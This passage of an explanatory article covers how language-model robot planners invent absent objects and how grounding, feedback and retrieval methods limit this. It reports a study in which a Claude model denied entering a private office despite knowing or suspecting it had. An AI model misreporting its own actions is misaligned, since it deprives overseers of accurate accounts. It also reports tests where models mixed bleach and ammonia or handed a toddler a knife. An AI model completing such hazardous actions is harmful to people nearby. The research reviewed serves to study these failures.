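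On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding a short statement to the prompt that the planner may decline raised the rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Much of the problem was therefore not an inability to recognize bad instructions. But every instruction in the test called for caution, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Judging whether the new prompt is useful would also require counting how often it makes the planner refuse valid instructions, such as "Put the mug in the dishwasher" when a dishwasher is present.

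By December 2026, these models are no longer the leading ones either. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes several current models and reports that Gemini 4 completed 16 of 20 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. That score counts only finished tasks, and a robot can fail a task for many reasons other than inventing an object. Newer models probably invent fewer objects, given how much they have improved at declining factual questions they can't answer, but success rates alone can't confirm this.

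A single picture is also weak evidence that something is absent, because the object may be out of view. A dishwasher under a counter, for example, may not be visible from the kitchen doorway. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more realistic test, in which a simulated agent receives directions to an object that is not in the named room. To succeed, the agent has to reach the room and explore it before answering "NOT-FOUND". Existing methods often explored too little and stopped early.

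## How false knowledge changes what a robot does

A chatbot that invents a dishwasher puts a wrong sentence on a screen, but in a robot, other programs act on that sentence. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that the consequences can be far more serious than those of an error in text. They can also be milder, because a robot that tries to open the imaginary dishwasher may discover that it isn't there.

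### One false statement, from goal to report

Suppose a user in the second kitchen says only, "Deal with the dirty mug." The planner assumes there is a closed dishwasher under the counter, but there are drawers there instead.

This gives the robot a wrong goal, (mug, inside, dishwasher). Nothing the robot observes in the room can directly show that a goal is wrong, but the robot will at least run into trouble when it tries to reach an impossible one. If a wrong goal involves real objects, such as turning on a shower to do the laundry, every skill may work and the robot may complete the wrong task without any trouble.

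The software may also add the dishwasher to its scene list. Unless the software records where each entry came from, the dishwasher looks like something the camera detected. When the user asks for a clean plate an hour later, the planner may send the robot back to the same drawers.

The mistake can first show up when the robot tries to open the door. If the skill finds no handle, it returns an error, but the same error could mean that the door is stuck or the arm is in the wrong position, so the planner may simply try again. If the gripper instead pulls open a drawer, which also has a handle, the software may record that the dishwasher is open.

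The robot might instead search the rest of the house for the dishwasher. This wastes time but does little damage, as long as the software has a rule for when to stop searching.

The mistake does more harm if the drawer is open. The robot puts the dirty mug on the clean towels inside, which the user can wash. But if it then pours in rinse aid because it takes the drawer for a dishwasher, it may ruin the drawer. By then there is evidence of the mistake in the room, but it comes too late to prevent the damage.

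Finally, the robot tells the user that the mug is in the dishwasher. A program that writes this report from the plan, without checking the kitchen again, will repeat the plan's mistake. A user who knows the kitchen would notice, but a visitor might not. If the robot saves the report, it could use it the next day as evidence that the kitchen has a dishwasher.

### Which observations correct a mistake

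An observation can correct a false statement only if it would be less likely were the statement true. Let *D* mean that there is a dishwasher and *e* be what the robot observes. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a dishwasher:

P(D | e) = P(e | D) · P(D) / [P(e | D) · P(D) + P(e | not D) · P(not D)].

Say the software starts with a 70% probability that the object is a dishwasher rather than a set of drawers. The robot pulls a handle and the front moves, which would happen 95% of the time with a dishwasher and 90% of the time with drawers. The probability rises only to 71%, so the robot learns almost nothing from the pull. Then it looks inside and detects no rack. This would happen 5% of the time with a dishwasher, perhaps because of a bad image, and 99% of the time with drawers. The probability that the object is a dishwasher falls to 11%.

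Models also differ in how well they respond to different kinds of evidence. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that steered a four-legged robot by sending speed and turning commands to a separate program that controlled its legs. In one task, the robot didn't complete its turn, and the model had to notice this in the next camera image. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher than the older Opus 4.6. In another task, invisible walls blocked the direct path to a visible goal, and Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. The paper concludes that the newer model was better at correcting itself but worse at replanning around obstacles it couldn't see.

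An invisible wall poses a similar problem to the drawer mistaken for a dishwasher. The path looks clear in the camera image, so the model has to infer the wall from the robot's lack of progress.

### Ten statements that all have to be true

The robot relies on at least ten statements to load the mug into the dishwasher in the first kitchen. The mug is on the table, it is empty, it is dishwasher-safe, and the path is clear. The dishwasher is under the counter, its door is closed, the door opens downward, the rack has a free space, and the dishes inside are dirty. The user has no other plans for the mug.

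If each statement is true with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the probability that all *n* are true is pⁿ. With ten statements at 95% each, this is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A robot can do better if it notices and repairs some of the errors in time. Let *r* be the share it repairs. Each statement then causes a failure with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the task succeeds with probability

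[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

If the robot repairs 80% of errors, each statement causes a failure only 1% of the time, and ten statements give 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. The table shows how quickly this changes with the number of statements:

| Statements needed | No errors repaired | 50% repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 15 | 46% | 68% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 82% |

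Fifteen statements is not an extreme case, since Li and colleagues' BEHAVIOR plans averaged 14.6 steps and a single step can have several preconditions.

Raising the reliability of each statement from 95% to 99% has the same effect as repairing 80% of the errors. Some recent progress seems to have come from repair. Berman and colleagues also tested models on simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. On problems where an attempt has a natural end, several generations of Claude models did about equally well on the first try, but the newer ones improved much more on later tries. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, as many of its first attempts at the pendulum were stronger.

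Repair can also introduce errors. If the robot's software "corrects" a share *f* of the true statements into false ones, each statement ends up true with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r.

With *p* at 95% and *r* at 80%, the benefit disappears once *f* reaches about 4.2%. This kind of overcorrection occurred in another of Berman and colleagues' experiments, in which language models supervised a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm, and could override its proposed movements. On average, the combination did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. Older supervisors removed most of that model's value, while the best recent ones kept performance close to what it achieved alone and helped on tasks that it couldn't do by itself.

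The calculation covers only knowledge, and a robot with perfect knowledge can still drop the mug. In the humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and the dishwasher task had a success rate of five in 90. If a robot's movements succeeded at the dishwasher rate, raising the probability of correct knowledge from 60% to 90% would raise overall success only from 3.3% to 5%. If its movements succeeded 95% of the time, the same improvement would raise overall success from 57% to 86%. False knowledge therefore accounts for more of the failures as robots become more dexterous.

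### When the errors are not independent

Real errors often share a cause. In the second kitchen, all five statements about the dishwasher's position, door, rack and contents are false because there is no dishwasher. If those five are always either all true or all false, and the other five are independent, the ten statements count as six independent ones. The chance that all ten are true without any repair is then 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

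The robot has everything right in 95% of attempts if all ten errors always occur together, and in 50% if no two ever occur together, because each error then spoils a different 5% of the attempts. The 60% from the simple calculation is therefore closer to the worst case than to the best.

A shared cause can make errors easier to repair, since one look under the counter corrects five statements at once. But it can also prevent repair, because if perception software labels the drawers as a dishwasher, a second look with the same camera and software will probably give the same answer.

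The average can also hide differences between homes. If all ten statements are true in nine out of ten kitchens, but each is true only half the time in the tenth, the average reliability is still 95%, and the robot has everything right in about 90% of its attempts. But in the tenth kitchen, which might lack a dishwasher, the robot has everything right only about once in a thousand attempts if errors are independent, so the family there could reasonably call it useless.

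### Cheap errors and permanent ones

Looking in the wrong cupboard and ruining a mug lower a robot's success rate equally if both stop the task. Looking in the wrong cupboard might take 20 seconds. If the robot's first guess is wrong 30% of the time, the average delay is six seconds, which hardly justifies asking the user.

Now suppose the mug is hand-painted and a dishwasher would strip the paint. The statement "The mug can withstand a dishwasher" is also 95% reliable, but the robot gets no sign that it is false before the machine has run. The repair rate for this statement is zero. If the robot repairs 80% of the other errors, the chance of success is

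0.99⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 87%.

If the robot attempts to wash many such mugs, it will ruin the paint on nearly 5% of them, even though this drop from 90% looks small. Noticing the damage afterwards won't restore the paint.

Actions that move objects are often harder to undo. Berman and colleagues observe that an error at any stage of grasping and placing an object can make the whole attempt fail, although a model can usually correct the error. A robot that fails to grasp a mug can usually try again, but not if it drops a glass and the glass breaks.

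Robots can already perform some dangerous actions when asked. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test by the group Robocurve with a pair of real robot arms. Robocurve gave three models five hazardous instructions, 20 times each. One instruction was to pour two containers into the same cup. It didn't mention that they were labelled bleach and ammonia. GPT-6 Astra completed this task in 10 of 20 trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4. The surviving records don't confirm what the containers held.

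Across all five tasks, Astra gave two safety refusals in 100 trials. Fable gave 20, all in response to an instruction to stab a baby doll. These results suggest that a model may fail to stop when the danger is visible in the scene but not stated in the instruction. They don't measure how often false beliefs cause harm, because Robocurve asked for the dangerous actions.

A third model, MolmoAct2, completed only six of its 100 tasks, largely because it couldn't perform the movements. Popular AI distinguishes this kind of failure from refusal. A robot can cause little harm because it is clumsy, and that protection will disappear as robots improve.

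### The same situation in text and in a simulated robot

A model may recognize a danger in a written question but miss it when controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), using the five latest generally available Claude models and six everyday scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which the model responded in text to a hypothetical situation and another in which it controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

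The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but with the simulated robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Poor scene grounding could explain the difference. A written scenario can tell the model which objects and people are present, so the model only has to judge what to do, whereas a model that controls a robot first has to identify them. If it mistakes a knife for a harmless object, it won't apply even a good rule about knives and toddlers. The count of 30 doesn't show how often such a mistake was the reason, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the drop in safety to models' failure to understand the environment.

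The denials are a different problem from a mistake about the scene. Fable 5.1 at least suspected that it had entered the office, so its report that it never had contradicted information it already had. A robot that has lost track of its position might honestly make the same report, but better sensors or a better map could fix that mistake.

"Knew or suspected" also covers two kinds of false report. A model that denies entering the office when it knows it did is being dishonest about a fact. If it only suspects that it went in, a flat denial claims more certainty than it has, and it should instead answer, "I may have gone in." Better sensors could turn the suspicion into knowledge, but wouldn't by themselves make the model report it.

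If a robot takes a wrong turn into a private office and then denies having been there, the denial may do more damage than the wrong turn for the person responsible for the robot. That person would have no obvious reason to check what the robot saw or recorded in the office, or to change the map.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues caution that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the figures are not real-world rates and don't show that a home robot would hand over a knife in 30% of encounters with toddlers. The difference between the text and robot results is more informative than either figure, because both tests used the same situations. The researchers conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot, where even smaller models can cause harm.

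### When less accurate observations helped

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a case where false information seemed to help a robot, even though the accumulation formula counts every false statement as a loss. Their robot arm had to open a *lockbox*, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts on a wooden panel. Each part had two positions, and a hidden mechanism controlled which parts could move at any moment. The robot succeeded if it moved one particular part within 20 steps.

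OpenAI's o1 model chose which part to move. After each action, it received one of three kinds of observation: a color image, a color image with depth information, or a correct written description of every part's position. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials with each kind.

The model solved 80% of the trials with each of the three inputs. It was fastest with ordinary color images, reaching 80% after 11 steps, compared with 15 for the correct description. But its account of what its last action had done was wrong in 21.7% of steps with color images, compared with 4.9% with the description. In the errors with the description, the changes it listed contradicted the text in its prompt.

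To test whether the misjudgments themselves could help, Zenkri and Brock removed the images and had GPT-4o solve a simulated lockbox. After each action, the simulator reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability. They ran 30 trials at each probability level, from 0% to 60%. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the trials when every report was true and almost three times as many when 40% were false. Above 40%, its success rate fell.

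The likely reason is that GPT-4o kept repeating itself. If a part didn't move, the next observation matched the last, and the model tended to repeat the same moves. Zenkri and Brock defined a loop as any sequence of at least three actions that occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were true. This share was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level, and conditions with fewer loops generally had more successes. A false report changed the prompt, which may have been enough to make the model try something else.

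So the study does not show that robots reason better with false information. When 40% of reports are false, they are not much more reliable than a coin toss. If GPT-4o did better with such reports, it was probably using the true ones poorly. Accurate reports did not hinder a simple program modeled on how people solve lockboxes. It learned from the true positions and solved every trial, reaching the 80% mark within nine steps.

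The "noise" here also differs from the noise defined earlier. Zenkri and Brock falsified reports of what an action had done, whereas the earlier measure counts a model's unusable answers. Mistakes also did little harm in the puzzle, where a wrong move used up one of 20 steps and broke nothing. In a kitchen, a false report that the dishwasher door is open could lead the robot to push a glass into the closed door.

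The evidence has other limits. Each kind of observation had ten trials, so the difference in speed depends on only a few attempts. The physical and simulated tests used different models, both now old. Zenkri and Brock therefore say only that the simulation makes their explanation plausible and doesn't directly explain what happened with the real robot. To break such loops, an engineer could have the software detect a repeated sequence and request a different action from the planner, which would add variety without giving the model false information.

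## Limiting the model to what the robot can see and do

Engineers can give a language model information about the scene at several points: in the prompt, while the model writes each word, when software chooses among its suggestions, after each action, or during training. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so their success rates are out of date. But many of the methods' weaknesses come from their design and would remain with a better model.

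### Scoring each skill by its chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a system for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills with short names such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". Google's PaLM language model didn't write a plan freely. Instead, the software calculated how probable PaLM found each skill's name as the next step, then multiplied this by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed at that moment:

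score = P(skill is a good next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current state).

The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the software added the skill's name to the prompt, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest.

Suppose our robot is holding the mug in front of the closed dishwasher. The language model gives "put the mug in the dishwasher" a probability of 0.6 and "put the mug on the counter" 0.3. With the door closed, the first skill has a 10% chance of success and the second 90%. The scores are

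0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27,

so the robot puts the mug on the counter, which frees its gripper to open the door.

SayCan's actual settings would have got this example wrong. For picking up an object, the estimate came from a neural network trained in simulation, which used the current camera image. For moving to an object, the estimate depended on distance, and the software already had the object's location. For putting an object down, the estimate was always 1, because the researchers found that the language model selected this skill only after the robot had picked something up. Both skills in our example would therefore get an estimate of 1, and the robot would push the mug against the closed door.

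Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. A plan counted as correct if at least two of three human judges approved it. For 11 of the instructions, the right plan depended on the current state of the robot and the room, such as whether the robot was already holding the drink it had to put on the counter.

| Method | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 state-dependent instructions |
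|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 84% | 64% |
| Same scoring without success estimates | 67% | 18% |
| Free writing, matched to the closest skill | 74% | 36% |

SayCan completed 74% of the instructions in the copy of the kitchen and 60% in the real one. Ahn and colleagues write that grounding nearly doubled performance, but the planning results show a smaller gain. Wrong plans fell by about half, from 33% to 16%. There are no execution results to compare for the versions without success estimates.

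Scoring completely removes one of the five failures described earlier, wording that the robot's software can't interpret, because every possible answer is the name of a skill. If the success estimates are good, it can also reduce the number of plans that are sensible in general but wrong for this room. It doesn't fix misperception, since bad success estimates caused 35% of SayCan's errors.

In the second kitchen, scoring could replace one failure with another. If "open the dishwasher" scores 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and "put the mug in the sink" scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the robot puts the mug in the sink, although the user asked for something else. The scores only rank the skills, so the robot picks the highest-scoring one even if all of them are bad choices.

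Ahn and colleagues gave "done" a fixed success estimate of 0.1 so that the robot would stop when no skill was feasible. But the language model must also assign "done" a high probability, which it probably won't at the start of a task. If that probability is 0.01, "done" scores 0.001, which is lower than even the score for opening the missing dishwasher. If "done" does score highest, the robot ends an impossible task with the same word it uses for a finished one. An engineer could set a minimum score and add a skill for telling the user what is missing.

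### Listing the objects in the prompt

SayCan's language model received no description of the room. *Embodied Task Planning with Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct approach, a system called TaPA that puts a list of objects in the prompt. TaPA photographs the room from several points. An object detector names the objects in each photo, and TaPA combines the names into one list without duplicates. A small language model then writes a plan from the list and the instruction. The researchers trained this model on 15,000 examples that GPT-3.5 wrote from correct object lists.

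They tested the system on 60 tasks in AI2-THOR. Volunteers judged whether each plan would work by comparing it with a correct list of the room's objects, but no robot carried out the plans.

| Model and input | Successful plans | Plans that failed because of an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, one image | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5, list of detected objects | 54.7% | 18.3% |
| TaPA, list of detected objects | 61.1% | 13.3% |

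The success rates are averages over four types of room. They correspond to 38 successful plans for TaPA and 34 for GPT-3.5, so the special training added only four. In kitchens, where plans are usually longer, both succeeded 28.6% of the time.

TaPA depends heavily on its detector. With about 23 photos per room, taken from the centers of different areas, it reached 61.1%. With 782 photos from all over the room, success fell to 42.0%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to false detections. The software never removes a name from the list, so a single mistaken label is enough to add an object. If the detector wrongly reports a dishwasher in 1% of photos and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is

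1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21% with 23 photos, and 1 − 0.99⁷⁸² ≈ 99.96% with 782.

Software could avoid much of this by requiring several photos of the same spot to agree.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that even a correct list doesn't stop a model from inventing objects. A list of names also leaves out states and distances. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, point out that a robot may see an object it can't reach, or a block it can't pick up because another block is on top. Current vision-language models can use the photos directly, which preserves more of this information. But other software then has no list to compare the plan with, unless a detector makes one separately.

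### Changing the probabilities while the model writes

SayCan has to score every skill at every step, which becomes slow when a robot can combine many actions with many objects. Grounded Decoding, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, combines the same two kinds of information one token at a time. For each possible next token *wₙ*, the software calculates

P_LM(wₙ | earlier tokens, instruction) × P_G(w₁ … wₙ | state).

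P_LM is the language model's probability, and P_G is a *grounding function*, which estimates how well the command so far suits the scene and the robot. "Pick up" gets a high value if the robot can pick up anything at all. The value drops later, if the command goes on to name an unsuitable object.

Suppose the model has written "put the mug in the" in the second kitchen. "Dishwasher" might score 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 and "sink" 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the next word is "sink". As with SayCan, the plan avoids the invented dishwasher, but the robot does something the user didn't ask for.

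A grounding function can also contain rules. In one test, the researchers assigned a value close to zero to commands that mentioned a knife, for safety. Another function favored the objects a particular user preferred. The method can therefore address unwanted results if somebody has written down what the user wants.

Grounding raised success from 28% to 50% on simulated tabletop tasks with blocks and bowls that were not among the prompt's examples. In a separate comparison, SayCan succeeded slightly more often than Grounded Decoding (64% versus 60%) but processed about 26 times as many tokens.

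The researchers also combined the method with SayCan on a real kitchen robot. For instructions that didn't name the object, such as "bring me the fruit", the share of correct plans rose from 33% with SayCan alone to 58% with the combination. When the instruction named the object, both versions planned correctly 85% of the time. All the necessary objects were in view, so these results don't show how the robot would handle a missing one.

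*3D-VCD*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, changes the probabilities without a separate grounding function. The same model runs twice, once with a description of the true scene and once with a distorted copy in which software has swapped some object labels or changed their positions. Each run gives every possible next token a *logit*, a raw score that the software later converts into a probability. The final score is

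z = (1 + α) · z_true − α · z_distorted,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, this is 2 · z_true − z_distorted.

Say a user asks whether the second kitchen has a dishwasher, and the distorted copy labels the drawers "dishwasher":

| Answer | True scene | Distorted scene | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| No | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The model would have answered "yes" from the true description alone, but the correction changes the answer to "no". The calculation amplifies any difference that the scene makes to the scores. If the scene has no effect, both runs produce the same scores, z, and the correction leaves them unchanged because 2z − z = z.

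The paper tests this on 3D-POPE, a version of the POPE questions for 3D scenes. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the original model answered "yes" 99.9% of the time. The correction lowered this to 75.1% and raised the share of "yes" answers that were right from 50.0% to 62.2%. The results were much weaker for absent objects that are common in general or likely in that kind of room, such as our missing dishwasher. Accuracy on those was only about 54% to 55%, compared with about 50% for always answering "yes".

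The supplement to *3D-VCD* also reports results on Chakraborty and colleagues' prompts for BEHAVIOR. For Qwen-14B, the share of invented objects fell from 53.9% to 1.5% when the whole scene had been replaced, but rose from 3.5% to 4.7% when only a needed object was missing, as in the second kitchen.

Even the large improvement may be hard to reproduce in a home. In these tests, the second run used the original prompt, in which the scene and the instruction matched. A robot in a kitchen without a dishwasher has no such prompt for comparison, and to write one, its software would first need to identify what was missing.

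### Reporting what happened after each action

In the first version of SayCan, the language model received no feedback on whether a skill had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added written feedback to the prompt. After each skill, an image classifier reported success or failure. In some tests, a person also listed the objects present. The 120 trials in the office kitchen included some in which a person deliberately made skills fail.

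| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Moving objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and carrying, undisturbed | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Fetching and carrying, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Using drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
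| All trials | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Individual rows cover few trials, but the overall pattern is clear. Feedback let the robot retry a failed skill or choose another, whereas SayCan without feedback had no explicit way to retry. In a tabletop demonstration, the model had to put any two blocks in a bowl. After a hint that the purple block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one.

Feedback can correct several kinds of failure, including a misperceived scene, but only after the robot has acted. The robot can recover from a stuck door this way, but feedback comes too late to protect a hand-painted mug in a running dishwasher. If the feedback indicates only that a step failed, the planner may still try the same drawers again. A false report of success is worse, because the robot continues as if the step had worked.

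Users can also correct a plan they don't want. In another demonstration, a person changed the task partway through and later told the robot to finish the previous task, and the model followed both instructions.

Huang and colleagues note that the language model sometimes proposed skills involving absent objects despite the feedback. Later systems, such as Berman and colleagues' four-legged robot, often replace the written report with a new camera image that the model has to interpret.

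### Training on experience in a simulated home

Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, trained the language model itself on experience from VirtualHome. A search program looked for action sequences that reached given household goals, earning 2 points for each part of a goal it met and losing 0.1 points per step. Separately, simulated agents acted at random while software recorded where each object went. The researchers turned both kinds of experience into text exercises, such as writing a plan or counting the objects on a table.

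A model can lose general knowledge when it trains on a narrow set of exercises. To limit this, the training program minimized

L_new + λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the error on the new exercises, θᵢ* and θᵢ are the values of one of the model's parameters before and during the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter was for ordinary text. The weight λ controls how strongly the program discourages changes to important parameters.

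GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, improved on the exercises. Its accuracy at counting objects rose from 30.4% to 67.0%. Its score for tracing an object's path through the house rose from 33.9 to 98.7 out of 100, compared with 59.5 for ChatGPT at the time. Its plans also became closer in wording to plans written by people, with the similarity score rising from 34.3 to 51.2 out of 100.

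None of these tests measures how often the model invents objects, and a plan can resemble a human one and still call for a dishwasher that isn't there. Training on one task didn't always improve performance on another. A smaller model trained without plan writing scored 14.5 on planning, down from 21.3 before any of this training.

Training like this is best suited to the first of the five failures, rules that are false everywhere, such as a wrong account of how doors work. It can also teach a model the names and actions that the robot's software accepts. But it can't teach the model what is in the kitchen where the robot is working. If every simulated kitchen had a dishwasher, training could even make the model more likely to assume that every kitchen has one. TaPA's training data vary more, because Wu and colleagues made 6,400 object lists from 80 scenes by swapping objects for others that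 might occur in the same type of room.

### Robots that skip the written plan

Much of this grounding now happens inside the models. Song and colleagues describe a shift from text-only planners to planners that take both images and text, some of them trained specifically on robot data. A vision-language-action model can omit the written plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network then gradually turns random noise into a short series of movements.

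When a model produces movements directly instead of a written plan, the robot's software has no words to misinterpret. But the model can still act as if a missing object were there, as in the earlier example of the model that reached for an absent bottle of salad dressing. This error may also be harder to catch in a series of joint angles than in a written plan, which a program can search for a word like "dishwasher".

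A vision-language-action model can also ignore the user's instructions. *LangForce* (2026) compared a model trained on camera images and instructions with one trained on images alone. On 24 simulated tasks, the version with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version without them 44.6%. The training and test scenes were so similar that the objects in view were usually enough to predict the task. A robot trained on such data might put a mug in the dishwasher when asked to put it in the sink.

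In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) argue that some errors would remain even if the model had perfect information about the scene. They define an *action hallucination* as a movement that violates physical constraints, for instance by passing through a solid obstacle. Unlike the definition used here, theirs doesn't require the model to invent an object or state.

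Their first argument concerns choices between separate safe movements. Suppose a robot can go around a kitchen island on the left or on the right. In many of these models, a small change in the random noise causes only a small change in the movement. If some noise values send the robot left and others send it right, then some values in between send it into the island. For two equally likely routes, their theorem implies that the probability *H* of an invalid movement is at least about

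H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *W* is half the gap between the two groups of safe movements, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the movement can change with the noise. This version leaves out a small correction for extreme noise values. If *W*/*L* is 0.1, at least 8% of the movements are invalid. More training data won't remove this minimum as long as the model uses both routes and changes smoothly between them.

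The second argument is that some tasks require precision, such as sliding a plate into a narrow slot, where only a small range of movements will work. If three dimensions of the movement have to be right, halving the tolerance in each requires the model to concentrate its movements eight times as densely to keep the same success rate. Generating the movement in many small refinement steps makes this easier. The third argument is that small chances of error add up over a long task, as in the earlier calculation with ten statements.

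These are mathematical results with small supporting simulations, so they don't show how often real robots make such mistakes. A model can avoid the problem at the island by always going left, but it then can't go right when the left side is blocked. Soh and Lim also suggest having a planner choose a side before the movement network starts. This brings back an explicit decision that other software can inspect, but the planner can still choose a blocked side.

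## Looking facts up in maps, memories and knowledge graphs

A robot can't see most of a house at any moment, but if it has been in the kitchen before, its software can look up whether there was a dishwasher. This is an example of *retrieval*, in which a program looks up stored information and gives it to the model with the question.

The software can draw on three kinds of store:

| Store | Example of an entry | Question it can answer |
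|---|---|---|
| Map or memory of this place | The dishwasher is in the kitchen, under the counter. | Is there a dishwasher here, and where? |
| General knowledge about tasks | A mug can go into a dishwasher only if the door is open. | What has to happen first? |
| Past examples | A complete plan for putting a plate in a dishwasher | What does a good plan for a similar task look like? |

Only the first can distinguish the kitchen with the dishwasher from the one with drawers.

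### From an instruction to a stored fact

For the mug task, retrieval has four steps:

1. The software stores facts about the house, often as *triples* that link two things by a relation, such as (dishwasher_1, is in, kitchen_1). Many linked triples form a *knowledge graph*, or a *scene graph* if they describe the rooms and objects of a building.
2. A program or the language model turns the instruction into a query, here a search for a mug and a dishwasher.
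3. The search returns the matching entries with their identifiers, or nothing.
4. The model writes its goal or plan with these identifiers, and other software rejects any identifier that isn't in the store.

An exact search for "dishwasher" would miss an entry called "dish machine". Many systems therefore convert the query and the stored names into vectors and return the closest entries. This helps with synonyms, but some entry is always the closest, even when none is correct. For example, "dish machine" might score 0.85 against "dishwasher", and "washing machine" 0.80. In a house without a dishwasher, a program that accepts scores above 0.75 would return the washing machine, and the robot might put a mug in it. Raising the minimum to 0.82 would fix this case but might exclude correct synonyms elsewhere.

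The format of the facts also matters. In the office tour described earlier, Walker and colleagues gave language models the robot's graph either as a list of triples or as sentences that a program generated by following paths through the graph. People rated the robot's answers as more factual when the models received sentences.

A store can contain measurements that ordinary text leaves out. *Safety Control of Service Robots with LLMs and Embodied Knowledge Graphs* (Qi, Kyebambo and colleagues, 2024) records the gripping force that different objects need, which would help a robot hold a wet mug.

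### Searching a building room by room

In *SayPlan* (2023), Rana, Haviland and colleagues had GPT-4 search a scene graph with four levels: floors, rooms, fixed objects such as a fridge, and movable objects such as a mug. The software first hid everything below the top level. GPT-4 could then "expand" a room to show its contents, or "contract" it again if nothing inside was relevant. For a task involving a mug, it would probably expand the kitchen but not the bathrooms.

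This kept the prompt short. The full graph of an office floor with 37 rooms took 6,731 tokens, but the search started with only 878. GPT-4 found the parts of the graph it needed in 86.7% of simple searches and 73.3% of complex ones, whereas GPT-3.5 almost always failed.

GPT-4 consistently failed at requests such as "Find me a bathroom with no toilet". This weakness is worrying for our second kitchen, where the important fact is also that something is missing, in this case a dishwasher. A database can handle such questions more reliably because it can count the dishwashers in a room and return zero.

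In 6.67% of the planning tasks, GPT-4's plan still contained places or objects that weren't in the graph, even though the map was correct and the software could return errors and request a new plan up to five times.

### OntoPlan's shared world model

SayPlan still put the relevant part of its graph into the prompt as text. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the graph in a database and gives the language model a search tool. One layer of the database defines the types of things and relations, a second holds the building's permanent layout, and a third holds the objects with their current states and positions.

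Search results, goals and plans all use the same names for objects and relations, so no program has to translate between them. The database also uses rules to derive new facts. If the robot carries a toothbrush into the exercise room, for example, a rule adds the fact that the toothbrush is in that room. In one house, such rules expanded 2,908 stored triples to 19,394.

To process the mug instruction, a language model component first searches for the objects. It can limit a search to a room or a floor and look up the shortest path between two places. If a limited search finds nothing, the search tool can widen it and suggest similar categories. The component then writes a summary that lists anything it did not find, which in the second kitchen should include the dishwasher. Another component writes the goal and is told to use only identifiers from the search. A conventional planning program,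 a kind explained in the next section, works out the steps.

Nam and colleagues wrote 150 feasible tasks for five houses, each in a small, medium and large version. The small versions had 50 to 121 objects and the large ones 954 to 1,269. One task was to wash a bowl in the dishwasher and put it back on a cabinet. A program checked each plan by applying its steps to a symbolic description of the house. All the systems used GPT-4o.

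OntoPlan succeeded in 89% of the tasks and used about 18,100 tokens per task. The researchers' own version of SayPlan succeeded in 27% with 216,000 tokens, and DELTA, another system that combines a language model with a planning program, in 13% with 100,600. To find out which part of OntoPlan made the difference, they replaced its search tool and its planning stage one at a time:

| Version | Success (small / medium / large) | Tokens per task (small / medium / large) |
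|---|---|---|
| Full OntoPlan | 92% / 90% / 84% | 17,100 / 17,500 / 19,700 |
| Whole scene in the prompt, no search | 86% / 90% / 84% | 18,100 / 32,500 / 72,700 |
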